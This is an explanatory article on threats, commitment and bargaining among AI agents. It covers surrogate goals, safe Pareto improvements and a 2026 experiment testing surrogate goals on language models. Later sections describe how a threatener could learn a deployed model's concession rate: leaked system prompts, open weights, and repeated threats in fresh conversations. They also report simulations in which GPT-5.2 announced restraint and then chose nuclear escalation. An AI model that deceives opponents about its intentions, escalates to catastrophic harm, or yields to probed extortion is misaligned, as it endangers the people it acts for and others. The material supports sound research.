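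Kokotajlo's consequentialists could not follow this rule because they ignore history, and other agents can follow it only if they know the history. A calculating gang may pass for a careless one, or use software that somebody else designed to disregard refusals. The target would then reward the kind of commitment it wanted to discourage. If the target instead mistakes a careless gang for a calculating one and refuses, it suffers 500 of harm from a threatener it could not have deterred.

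Another idea is to avoid finding out what the other side has done. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an advanced AI could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and weakened the claim, saying only that the approach may stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Although an agent is hard to pressure if it doesn't look at what the other side has done, two agents that both avoid looking can still make incompatible commitments.

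### Refusing with a chosen probability

A target can concede occasionally without making threats profitable. The break-even concession rate in the running example is 25%, so if the target visibly concedes 24% of the time, a committed threatener would lose an average of 1.2 per threat and so doesn't make one. If a threat arrives anyway, the target loses 404 on average, which is less than the 500 it would lose if it always refused but still about four times the cost of paying.

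The target must concede less often as the demand rises, because the threatener's break-even rate falls. The target also needs a margin for error, because a threatener who values the concession at 110 instead of 100 breaks even at 23% and would profit from a target that concedes 24% of the time. A bluffer never carries out a threat, so it loses only 10 by making one and profits if more than 10% of targets concede. The target must therefore concede less often to threats that it doubts.

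Threateners must also be able to see the probability. A threatener who knew only the target's past responses would need roughly 2,000 of them to distinguish a 24% rate from a 26% rate with much confidence. A program can display the probability in its code, but a person who has drawn "refuse" will be tempted to draw again, and threateners know it.

Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to honest disagreements in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent can accept a deal it considers unfair, as long as the other side averages less than the agent thinks is fair. In the earlier example, the second agent thinks each should get 5, and the first demands 6.25. If the second accepts slightly less than 80% of the time, the first averages slightly less than 5 and gains nothing from the larger demand. The second averages about 3, which is better than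 fighting every time. But about one negotiation in five fails, even if both sides are sincere. The same rule applies to threats, except that the target considers any gain for the threatener unfair.

### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Many bargaining rules start from what would happen if talks failed, so a party can get a better deal by making failure worse for the other side. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study parties that spend money on "guns" to strengthen their threats, which leaves less for them to share. If a bargaining rule ignored threats, the parties would have no reason to buy guns.

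Suppose a farmer controls a river, and a neighbour downstream can pay him to share it. Before any payment, his options are worth the following:

| The farmer's choice | Farmer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Keep most of the water | 40 | 10 |
| Share it | 30 | 50 |
| Poison the river | 20 | −60 |

Sharing produces the largest total, 80. One established rule starts from an all-out fight, in which each side tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible, and splits the gains from avoiding it equally. The farmer's best weapon is poison, which would leave the two with a total of −40. Avoiding the fight gains them 120, or 60 each, so he ends up with 80 and his neighbour with nothing. Without the poison, his best weapon would be keeping the water, and he would end up with 55 and his neighbour with 25, so having the poison gains him 25 even though he never uses it.

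The ROSE value, a rule proposed in 2022, starts from what the farmer would do if he simply looked after himself, which is to keep the water. The neighbour pays him slightly more than 10 to share it instead, and each ends up with about 40. Poison makes no difference, because using it would not be in his interest. (The name stands for random-order surplus extraction, since in more complicated games the rule averages over every order in which the players could make such offers.)

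The proof that ROSE resists threats covers only harm that a player can inflict regardless of what the other does. Suppose the neighbour can block the farmer's road without losing anything herself, and will do so only if he keeps the water, which would then be worth 25 to him instead of 40. If she makes the first offer, he shares the water for nothing, which leaves him with 30 and her with 50. If he makes the first offer, they get 40 each. ROSE averages the two outcomes, so he gets 35 and she gets 45. A harsher blockade would gain her nothing more, so the rule gives her no reason to make the threat worse. But ordinary extortion is conditional in the same way, so ROSE makes it less profitable but still worthwhile. ROSE also does not deter a threatener who has committed to a different rule.

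### Threats against a group

A refuser may become useful to a threatener as an example to others. *Blackmail, continued* (2014) describes American prosecutors who pile up charges to persuade defendants to plead guilty to a lesser one. To keep this threat believable, they must occasionally take somebody who refuses to trial and seek a severe sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that he will reject every offer may be volunteering for that role. (A prosecutor may also have independent reasons to go to trial, so not every plea offer is a threat in Schelling's sense.)

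Suppose a threatener faces ten targets with the payoffs from the running example, and must threaten all of them or none because it cannot tell them apart. It gains 90 from each target that pays and loses 30 on each one that refuses. It makes 780 if one target refuses and 60 if seven do. With eight refusers it would lose money, so it stays away. A lone refuser therefore loses 500 instead of 100 and protects nobody. If seven targets refuse, the group loses 3,800, compared with 1,000 if everyone pays. If eight refuse, the group loses nothing.

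Refusers would be safer if they could prove that they will refuse, but this may not be enough to protect them. If the threatener spares a known refuser, other targets may conclude that refusing works for anyone. The threatener can safely spare the refuser only if the other targets understand that it can tell who will really refuse, so a refuser's safety depends partly on what other targets believe.

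Many threateners could not punish all their targets at once. A commenter on *Blackmail, continued* argues that American courts could not cope if defendants stopped pleading guilty, because plea bargains may settle more than 90% of cases. If the threatener in the example could punish only one of its ten targets, and all ten refused, each would lose 50 on average, which is less than they would lose by paying. But if nine paid, the tenth would certainly suffer the harm if it refused. It can therefore be stable for everyone to refuse or for everyone to pay.

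To move from giving in to refusing, members of a threatened group could set up a common fund to compensate those who are punished, or they could reward refusal by whoever has the least to lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a single target might benefit from splitting into several agents with the same values. If the threatener needs all of them to give in, each may hold out in the hope that the others will give in, and none wants to give in if the harm may follow anyway. The essay leaves open whether this would work, since a threatener might also target the agents one by one.

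### Committing in stages

In most of the models so far, an agent commits completely or not at all. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in June 2026, starts from program games but lets two AI agents commit at different times and in stages. Before they bargain, each can restrict the programs it might later use, open or close channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. Bargaining starts once each knows the other's final program. If their demands are incompatible, each does what its program specifies for that case, which may mean conflict.

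An agent can make part of its policy visible early and learn more before it settles the rest. A target might first commit never to reward a threatener who commits after it does, and decide later how to treat threats that were already in place. This would reduce the pressure to choose a whole policy in haste. It works only if the threatener can verify the partial commitment and who committed first. While the target is still deciding the rest, the threatener may make a commitment that the partial one does not cover.

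DiGiovanni also explains why an agent might close its communication channels while it waits to commit. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet credibly commit to it. Bob would like to commit to a high demand now, but only if Alice will learn of his commitment and adapt to it. If she shows him that she cannot learn of it, he has less reason to commit. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob may close his channels too.

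The model does not predict which side will win. Unlike the theory of program equilibrium, it does not assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other or that their commitments will be compatible, so it allows for harmful clashes. It does assume that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It also covers only two agents at a time, so it leaves out reputation and making an example of one agent that refuses. DiGiovanni presents the model as a starting point, with the main implications still to come.

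## Giving an AI agent a substitute goal to absorb threats

When a target refuses to give in to a committed threatener, the threatener destroys something the target values. If an AI agent does the negotiating, the person or organisation it acts for (its principal) could try to redirect the threat to something worthless by giving the agent an additional goal, called a surrogate goal. The agent takes threats against this goal as seriously as threats against the principal.

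The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed this idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann published the first account in 2017, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. He imagined a woman who faces death threats and makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses and he makes it, she has lost nothing she originally cared about. Such spheres never turn up by accident, so the new goal does not interfere with the rest of her life. People can rarely change their goals this way, but an AI system's designers might be able to choose its goals.

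### Burning $100 instead of spending it on advertising

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's AI agent decides how to respond. He tells it to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements.

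The payoffs below are five times those in the first section's running example, so Alice's break-even concession rate is still 25%. If Bob leaves the market, he loses $500 and Alice gains $500. The advertisements would do $2,500 of damage, and making either threat costs Alice $50.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Value the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either threat, and the agent concedes | 450 | −500 | −500 |
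| The agent refuses, and Alice runs the advertisements | −150 | −2,500 | −2,500 |
| The agent refuses, and Alice burns $100 | −150 | 0 | −2,500 |

Suppose the agent cannot be sure that Alice will carry out her threats, and concedes to 60% of them. If she always carries out a refused threat, she gains an average of $210 per threat, whether she threatens to advertise or to burn money. Bob loses an average of $1,300 when she threatens to advertise and $300 when she threatens to burn money. The surrogate goal therefore saves him an average of $1,000 per threat at no cost to her. He still loses the market in the 60% of cases where the agent concedes.

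The two concession rates have to match. If the agent conceded to only 50% of burning threats, Alice would gain $150 from them on average and would go back to threatening advertisements. If it conceded to 70%, she would gain $270, so Bob would lose the market more often and attract more extortionists.

If Bob's agent responds to both kinds of threat in exactly the same way, Alice has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to concede to advertising threats, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this changes how the agent treats a rival who has never heard of the surrogate goal. He could also offer Alice a small discount, so that a threat to burn $99 works as well as a threat to spend $100 on advertising. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, calls a policy α-concession-equivalent if the agent is equally likely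 to concede to a surrogate threat and to an equally credible ordinary threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. Here α is 100/99. An agent can follow such a policy without any wider change to its preferences.

Baumann also considered a surrogate goal that the principal would be pleased to see violated. Bob's agent might treat a $100 gift to Bob's favourite charity as a disaster, so Alice would make the gift as punishment if the agent refused her demand. Baumann thought this version especially brittle, because the agent must not try to prevent gifts unrelated to threats.

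### Refusing, or learning to hate conceding

A public policy of refusing threats would cost Bob nothing when it deterred a threat, but each threat that still arrived would cost him $2,500, compared with an average of $300 under the surrogate goal. Refusal is better only if it prevents more than 88% of threats. The surrogate goal protects Bob best against threateners whom a policy of refusal would not deter, provided they notice the substitute.

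Bob could instead change his agent's values so that it hates giving in, and let everyone see the change. The agent would normally lose 500 by conceding and 2,500 by refusing. If he adds a dislike of conceding worth more than 2,000, the agent prefers to refuse, like the proud man in Schwarz's reply to functional decision theory. Unlike an agent that merely promises to refuse, it isn't tempted to give in when a threat arrives. But Alice can overcome a fixed dislike by threatening greater harm. Bob doesn't share the dislike, so he suffers the full $2,500 whenever deterrence fails, and his agent may also turn down a good offer that it mistakes for a threat.

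Another change is to make the agent value punishing extortionists. The prospect of retaliation raises their break-even concession rate. Baumann also mentions researcher Stuart Armstrong's proposal to limit how bad an agent considers any outcome. If Bob's agent counted every loss above $1,000 as $1,000, it would have no reason to give in to a demand for $1,000 or more. But Bob would still suffer the real damage if the threat were carried out, and the agent would take too few precautions against fires and floods.

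Baumann calls defences that make threats less profitable "threatener-hostile". They give threateners a reason to punish anyone who adopts them, and the punishment would be aimed at what the target actually values. A surrogate goal gives threateners no such reason if it leaves their profits unchanged. He therefore suggests adopting a surrogate goal before adding hostile defences, so that any punishment is aimed at the surrogate. He does not consider the risk of punishment a decisive argument against hostile defences. A threatener who will meet only one target gains little by punishing it, so the danger comes mainly from threateners who want to discourage other targets from adopting such defences or who have already committed to punishing them.

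### Safe Pareto improvements

A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. To tell whether a change meets this condition, people usually need to know what would have happened without it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021, journal version 2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for changes that people can recognize as Pareto improvements without predicting what would otherwise have happened.

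In their setting, principals send delegates to play a game for them. By default, the delegates play the original game, G, as well as they can. The principals can instead tell them to play a different game, G′, with fewer options and different goals. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if every principal is certain to do at least as well when the delegates play G′ as when they play G, judged by the principal's own original values. (Oesterheld and Conitzer include the case where nobody gains, and call the improvement strict if somebody might.)

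Their main example is a dispute between two countries over a desert with oil under it. Each sends a delegate who may demand the desert or hold back, and who may bring an army or come unarmed. An army always gives a country an advantage, so by default both bring one, and if both demand the desert they fight a devastating war. The two governments could agree to send unarmed delegates and tell them to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war:

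| What the delegates do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies | Payoffs the unarmed delegates act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument assumes two things about the delegates. First, they never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and removing such options does not change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in option names and payoff scale. Under these assumptions, the unarmed delegates make the same demands as armed ones would have made, but a clash gives each country 1 instead of −3.

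The governments do not have to know how likely a clash is. If each delegate demanded the desert a quarter of the time, they would go to war one time in 16, and the agreement would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Other probabilities would change the gain but could not make it negative. Each government must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because an army would easily defeat an unarmed delegate. Programs that read each other's code can do this, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such programs can reach any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, provided that each player's default payoff is at least its threat point.

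A surrogate goal is one-sided, since only Bob has to give his agent new instructions. Burning money gives Alice and the agent the same payoffs as advertising does, so they should bargain the same way over either. Every outcome is then at least as good for Alice and Bob as before. DiGiovanni calls this an approximate safe Pareto improvement, because the small discount for Alice may lead her to demand slightly more.

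Bob could also offer Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, but he would first have to estimate what she would otherwise have gained. Such estimates can prevent any deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain this in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Each gets −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. When both drivers expect to win 5, no fixed settlement satisfies them, because they can get at most 6 in total.

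Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the drivers write their choices on paper and sign a contract that turns each pair of choices into actions and payments. In one version, the second driver has an extra option that helps the first driver, but he would never choose it without being paid. The contract can then move every payoff halfway towards 5, so that −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 4. The relative sizes of the payoffs stay the same, and the drivers should choose on paper as they would have on the road.

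The contract cannot eliminate crashes, because giving each driver −2 when both write "dare" requires making them really crash five times in 12. If they never crashed, daring would be less risky and they would choose differently. A surrogate goal avoids this remaining harm because the agent, unlike the drivers, regards the harmless outcome as a disaster. The approach therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can make an agent regard it that way.

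A safe Pareto improvement is safe only compared with the default. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the theory's justification, as DiGiovanni explains. Bob does better with a surrogate goal than with an agent that bargains as usual, but he might do better still with something else, such as an agent that refuses every threat.

### The 2026 experiment with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported what they believed to be the first experiments on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an overpriced directory listing or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost it. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless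 threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model can only give in or refuse.

The researchers tested the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. All three models were at least two years old when the results appeared. In preliminary trials, some models tended never to give in, which would have made equal treatment trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers wrote longer instructions to correct both tendencies. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can transfer a given response from one threat to another, but gives little evidence of how it would respond without such instructions.

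They compared four methods:

1. A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
3. A three-step procedure asked the model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, then had it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary one, and finally asked for a response to the rewritten text. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
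4. A variant of that procedure used a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

To measure success, the researchers took up to 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the model conceded to the ordinary threat before the change with how often it conceded to the surrogate threat afterward. They squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the results. Squaring keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. If a model concedes 20 percentage points too often in one scenario and 20 points too rarely in another, its overall concession rate is right, but the mean squared difference is 0.04. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about three points.

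With only 20 answers per policy, chance alone makes two identical policies look different. If both have a true concession rate of 50%, the typical apparent gap is about 16 points. The researchers corrected for this, so some of their estimates came out slightly below zero.

Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The order was the same across the models. GPT-3.5 was a poor test of the three-step procedure because it refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. It did better after training on its own earlier answers than after training on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

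Even a small mismatch would give Alice a reason to prefer the advertising threat. If Bob's agent conceded to 60% of advertising threats but only 57% of burning threats, she would earn $18 less on average by threatening to burn money than by threatening to advertise. To make her choose the burning threat again, the agent would have to respond to a threat to burn $58 as it does to a threat to spend $100 on advertising. None of the experiments included a threatener who chose between the two threats, so they do not show whether the better methods were accurate enough to deflect real threats.

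A surrogate goal should also not change the agent's other behaviour. The researchers tested this with 1,216 situations in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. In some, a wildfire was "threatening" a house full of cash, which tested whether the word misled the model. The next table gives the approximate change in how often models acted to save the money.

| Method | Typical change in behaviour |
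|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Single prompt, without such reasoning | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had almost no effect on responses to ordinary threats, and did not make models generally more willing to give in to pointless threats. They also had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on some of these tests, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. The single prompt also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness. On 197 statements of opinion, the three-step procedure left the models' answers unchanged, but the single prompt made GPT-4 refuse far more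 often.

The three-step procedure has few side effects because the first step finds no surrogate threat in most texts, and the model then answers the original text as usual. When the first step does find one, the model that makes the decision receives only an ordinary threat, so perfect detection and rewriting would guarantee that surrogate and ordinary threats are treated equally. If a model did all three steps in one conversation, its context would include the fact that burning the money does no harm, which might lead it to refuse. An explanation full of game theory might also lead it to answer like a game theorist.

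Mistakes in the first two steps can still prevent a match. Some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it until the researchers clarified the prompt. Real disputes may also have no obvious translation. For example, if Bob could answer hostile advertisements with his own campaign, it is unclear how his agent should respond to a threat to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

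### Whether the threatener can trust the surrogate goal

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent cares about money being burned. If she thinks the goal is a trick, she threatens to advertise, and Bob is no worse off than before. But she has good reason to be suspicious, because Bob would gain by pretending. If the pretense worked, she would threaten to burn money, and his agent could refuse every time without Bob losing anything.

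An agent that really has a substitute goal has reason to hide it, because others who learn of it may threaten it. The agent might also try to drop the goal or protect it with another substitute. Yudkowsky, who had independently proposed a similar idea, thought this instability made the idea unworkable. Baumann replied that the agent could also value keeping its new goals, and that an updateless agent would not need to change its goals at all, because it could adopt a policy of taking such threats seriously.

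Observers often infer what an agent values from what it does. In a follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann noted that relying on behaviour in this way conflicts with the aim of leaving the agent's other behaviour unchanged. An agent that never uses resources to prevent platinum spheres gives no sign of caring about them. It could waste some resources on preventing them to convince observers, or its designers could make its goals open to inspection. The three-step procedure might help because a threatener could read its prompts and the short program that connects them, but he would also need proof that Bob was using them.

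In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can check afterwards by watching the game, such as a promise not to use a certain option. A threatener cannot check a promise of equal treatment as easily, because each threat shows only one response to one kind of threat.

### When the original threat is still more attractive

Even a threatener who trusts the surrogate goal may have private reasons to prefer the original threat. Suppose the advertisements would win Alice $60 of new business, so their net cost to her is only $40. At a 60% concession rate, she gains $234 on average by threatening to advertise and $210 by threatening to burn $100. Bob doesn't know about the new business, so he cannot tell that his terms are too strict.

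He can respond by making the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out. If his agent took a threat to burn $39 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on advertising, Alice would switch to threatening to burn money. But she would then break even if the agent conceded to about 17% of burning threats, and so would other rivals, who previously needed 25%. An agent that concedes to one threat in five would therefore start to attract rivals who used to leave it alone. Baumann considered this trade-off unavoidable when threateners have private information. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) modelled it for threateners who know their own costs.

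A threatener might also combine a threat against the surrogate goal with one against the original goal to put more pressure on the target. Baumann's remedy is a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as preventing platinum spheres of any size, with larger ones counting as worse. The threatener can then raise the stakes by threatening a larger sphere. If several relatives want to keep the same person alive and each adopts a different surrogate goal, a death threat still pressures all of them at once, while a threat against one surrogate does not, so they would have to coordinate their surrogate goals.

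### When conflict becomes cheap

Once a refusal no longer harms Bob, he would like his agent to refuse more often, so he might train it to be tougher before it takes over his negotiations. If Alice foresees this, she will ignore the surrogate goal and threaten to advertise, and the tougher agent will then bring Bob more real harm. The dispute over the desert has the same problem. Governments that expect a harmless clash may appoint more aggressive delegates, who are dangerous if the agreement to come unarmed fails.

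DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might reassure the other side. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not joined the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side would not join. This agent meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

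Bob may avoid much of the problem by first giving his agent the surrogate goal and then leaving every later decision to it. The agent then has no reason to become tougher, because it regards burned money as a real loss. But if Bob keeps making decisions himself, his knowledge of the surrogate goal may influence them. The same problem could arise if he set a demand before giving the agent the goal but already expected the goal to protect him.

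### Choosing among improvements

Two parties may both want a safe Pareto improvement and still disagree about which one. In the desert dispute, one plan might treat an unarmed clash as a draw, while another might let the first country annex the desert peacefully. If each government insists on the plan it prefers, they have a new bargaining problem and may still end up at war.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a government can gain without winning this argument. It can accept any plan the other side proposes that leaves no room for further safe improvement. In a dispute like this, every such plan avoids war, and even the less favoured country would rather lose the desert peacefully than fight. If both governments do this, they still need a rule for choosing a plan, but Oesterheld and Conitzer consider that a smaller problem.

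Another approach lets the parties bargain as usual and renegotiate only if they fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that keep their original demands but, if those demands clash, replace the conflict with a better outcome when their renegotiation proposals match. Suppose two AI systems demand 50% and 80% of the influence over a successor, and the second has threatened to set off a doomsday device. They could agree in advance that if their demands clash, each may try to take control but neither will use such a device.

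Such a fallback could encourage larger demands if it were too generous. According to DiGiovanni, each party can avoid this by accepting only fallbacks that leave the other side no better off than if it had conceded everything. If both offer a set of such fallbacks, they can find one in common, and neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. The proof assumes that the parties commit independently, that each can check how the other's program would have treated different opponents, and that neither expects the other to punish it for taking part. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds when one party commits first, but says this needs checking.

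All these arrangements fail if somebody rules them out too early. An agent in a race to make commitments may bind itself before considering them. Developers might also forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution that would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if no human were left to ask. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether language models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and whether reading about these improvements changes the models' advice. DiGiovanni writes that, in the centre's informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about the idea even with plenty of background material.

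## How language models respond to threats, and who can find out

An AI agent has a policy toward threats even if nobody chose one, because it will give in to some share of the threats it receives. If the agent runs on a commercial language model, a threatener may be able to learn that share more easily than a kidnapper could learn what a government will do. The model's developer may publish rules for its behaviour, and anyone with an account can try out threats on the model and count how often it gives in.

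### Ways to learn a model's policy

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent can grant refunds. A customer demands a refund he is not owed and threatens to spend the evening posting false reviews if he doesn't get it. Before making the threat, he would like to know how the agent will respond.

He could start with the developer's published rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior." OpenAI posts new versions publicly online. It has also released prompts that it used to evaluate its models, so outsiders can repeat those tests.

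*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic mostly prefers good judgement to strict rules, but sees a case for rules where mistakes would be very costly, where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation." That last reason resembles the argument for a no-concessions policy. If an agent decides case by case, others have a reason to look for a case in which it will give in.

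However, the passage is about when, in general, rules work better than judgement. It contains no promise that Claude will refuse extortion, and the customer could not work out a concession rate from it. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may differ from what the document describes, and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

The shop's own instructions may be more useful to the customer. A business that uses a language model usually writes a system prompt, which is text the model receives before each conversation. The prompt might set the largest refund the agent can grant without asking a human. Some companies publish these instructions, and users sometimes get a model to repeat them. A leaked copy could give him an exact limit, but the shop may have changed the limit since, and the model may not always follow it.

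Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The customer can then run the model on his own computer, try thousands of threats without anyone noticing, and look for the wording that works best. He still learns less than he would from reading source code in a program game. Checker can prove what a short program will do, but nobody can realistically prove what a model with billions of weights will do, so the customer has to run it and observe its responses. The shop may also have trained its copy further, in which case it may respond differently from his.

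Someone making a threat who cannot test the model itself can look at how related models behave. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes an earlier study, with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores, and Claude adapted flexibly. Payne found striking parallels in newer models. However, a general tendency to cooperate is only a rough guide, because it does not show how often a model gives in to a particular demand.

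### Testing a model a hundred times

Suppose the customer makes the same threat to the model in 100 separate conversations, and the model concedes in 10 of them. Its estimated concession rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 18%. In the running example, a committed threatener needs a rate above 25% to make money. If the true rate were 25%, only about one test in 7,000 would produce 10 concessions or fewer, so he can be confident the threat would lose him money.

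A short test is much less informative. One concession in ten trials also gives an estimate of 10%, but the interval runs from below 1% to about 45%.

Even the longer test would not discourage every threatener. The next table uses the costs from the first section and assumes the model concedes 10% of the time, whatever the demand.

| Threatener | Break-even rate | Average result per threat |
|---|---|---|
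| Committed, demands 100 | 25% | −18 |
| Bluffing, demands 100 | 10% | 0 |
| Committed, demands 1,000 | 3% | +72 |

The bluffer cannot tell from 100 trials whether to go ahead, because his break-even rate is inside the interval. The third threatener can expect a profit, because the whole interval is above his break-even rate of 3%. If a target never concedes, he would need to see about 100 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that its concession rate is below 3%. The first threatener would need to see only 11, because his break-even rate is higher.

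A threatener can also try many wordings and use the most effective one, so the model's concession rate for that wording matters more than its average rate. But the wording that does best in his tests may have done so partly by luck. If he tests 20 wordings 100 times each, and the model's true concession rate is 10% for every one of them, the best will probably still show a rate of about 16%. He would need to test that wording again before relying on it.

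All this assumes that the model cannot tell a trial from a real threat and answer the two differently.

### One policy in many copies

If 10 out of 100 human shopkeepers give in to a threat, the next one may be someone who always gives in or someone who never does. A thousand shops that use the same model with the same instructions all have the same policy, so a threatener can learn how they all respond by testing one. He may not even have to approach a shop, because he can test the model from his own account.

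A weakness in one copy therefore exposes every shop, which gives the developer a reason to make the model firm. If the developer loses business when its customers lose money, it has reason to count the benefit to all thousand shops, unlike the organisations that bought too few backups against ransomware. Its position is much like that of a chain store with branches in a thousand towns, except that challengers can come at the same time.

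A customer who is refused can start a new conversation and repeat his threat to a copy of the agent that doesn't remember the first one. If the agent concedes 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, he has a 65% chance of at least one concession in ten attempts. If repeating the threat takes almost no effort, he can gain from threatening even at a concession rate that would have deterred him if he had only one attempt. The shop could prevent this by keeping a record of each customer's threats and giving the same answer every time.

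Test results are a less reliable guide to how a model will respond in a shop that gives it different instructions. Oesterheld and colleagues, for example, instructed models to "ALWAYS give in to highly effective threats" in their surrogate-goal experiment, so trials without that instruction would have been a poor guide to how the models behaved with it. A new version of the model can also respond differently from the old one.

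Suppose the customer measured a concession rate of 10%, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the shop has since changed its instructions in a way that raises the rate to 60%. He then expects an average rate of 25%, which is his break-even rate. If he thinks a change is any more likely than that, he expects to gain by making the threat despite his test result. A shop with a firm policy therefore has a reason to announce when its model and instructions have stayed the same.

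### A record of restraint in simulated nuclear crises

Samancioglu (2025) studied how threats affect the answers of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, using 3,390 responses across ten kinds of task and six threat conditions. The threats made some answers worse and others better. The study did not measure whether models gave a threatener something they wanted, so its results do not show how often models concede.

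Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash threaten each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that reached 1,000, with 450 marking the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

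The models remembered what their opponents had done, with recent turns counting most. GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, at least in games without a deadline. Its opponents believed it, and they escalated because they did not expect it to hit back. In Payne's view it had earned credibility for passivity, so its rivals bullied it. Its behaviour changed sharply in games with a deadline:

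| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest escalation in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |

Opponents who relied on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint misjudged it badly. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 usually did less than it announced, and predicted a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign instead. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and here it turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

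GPT-5.2 became more aggressive as the deadline approached, because a losing side had nothing to gain by waiting any longer, whereas an ordinary incumbent in the chain-store game becomes softer near the end. Tests of how a model responds to threats should therefore include a deadline if the real threat will have one.

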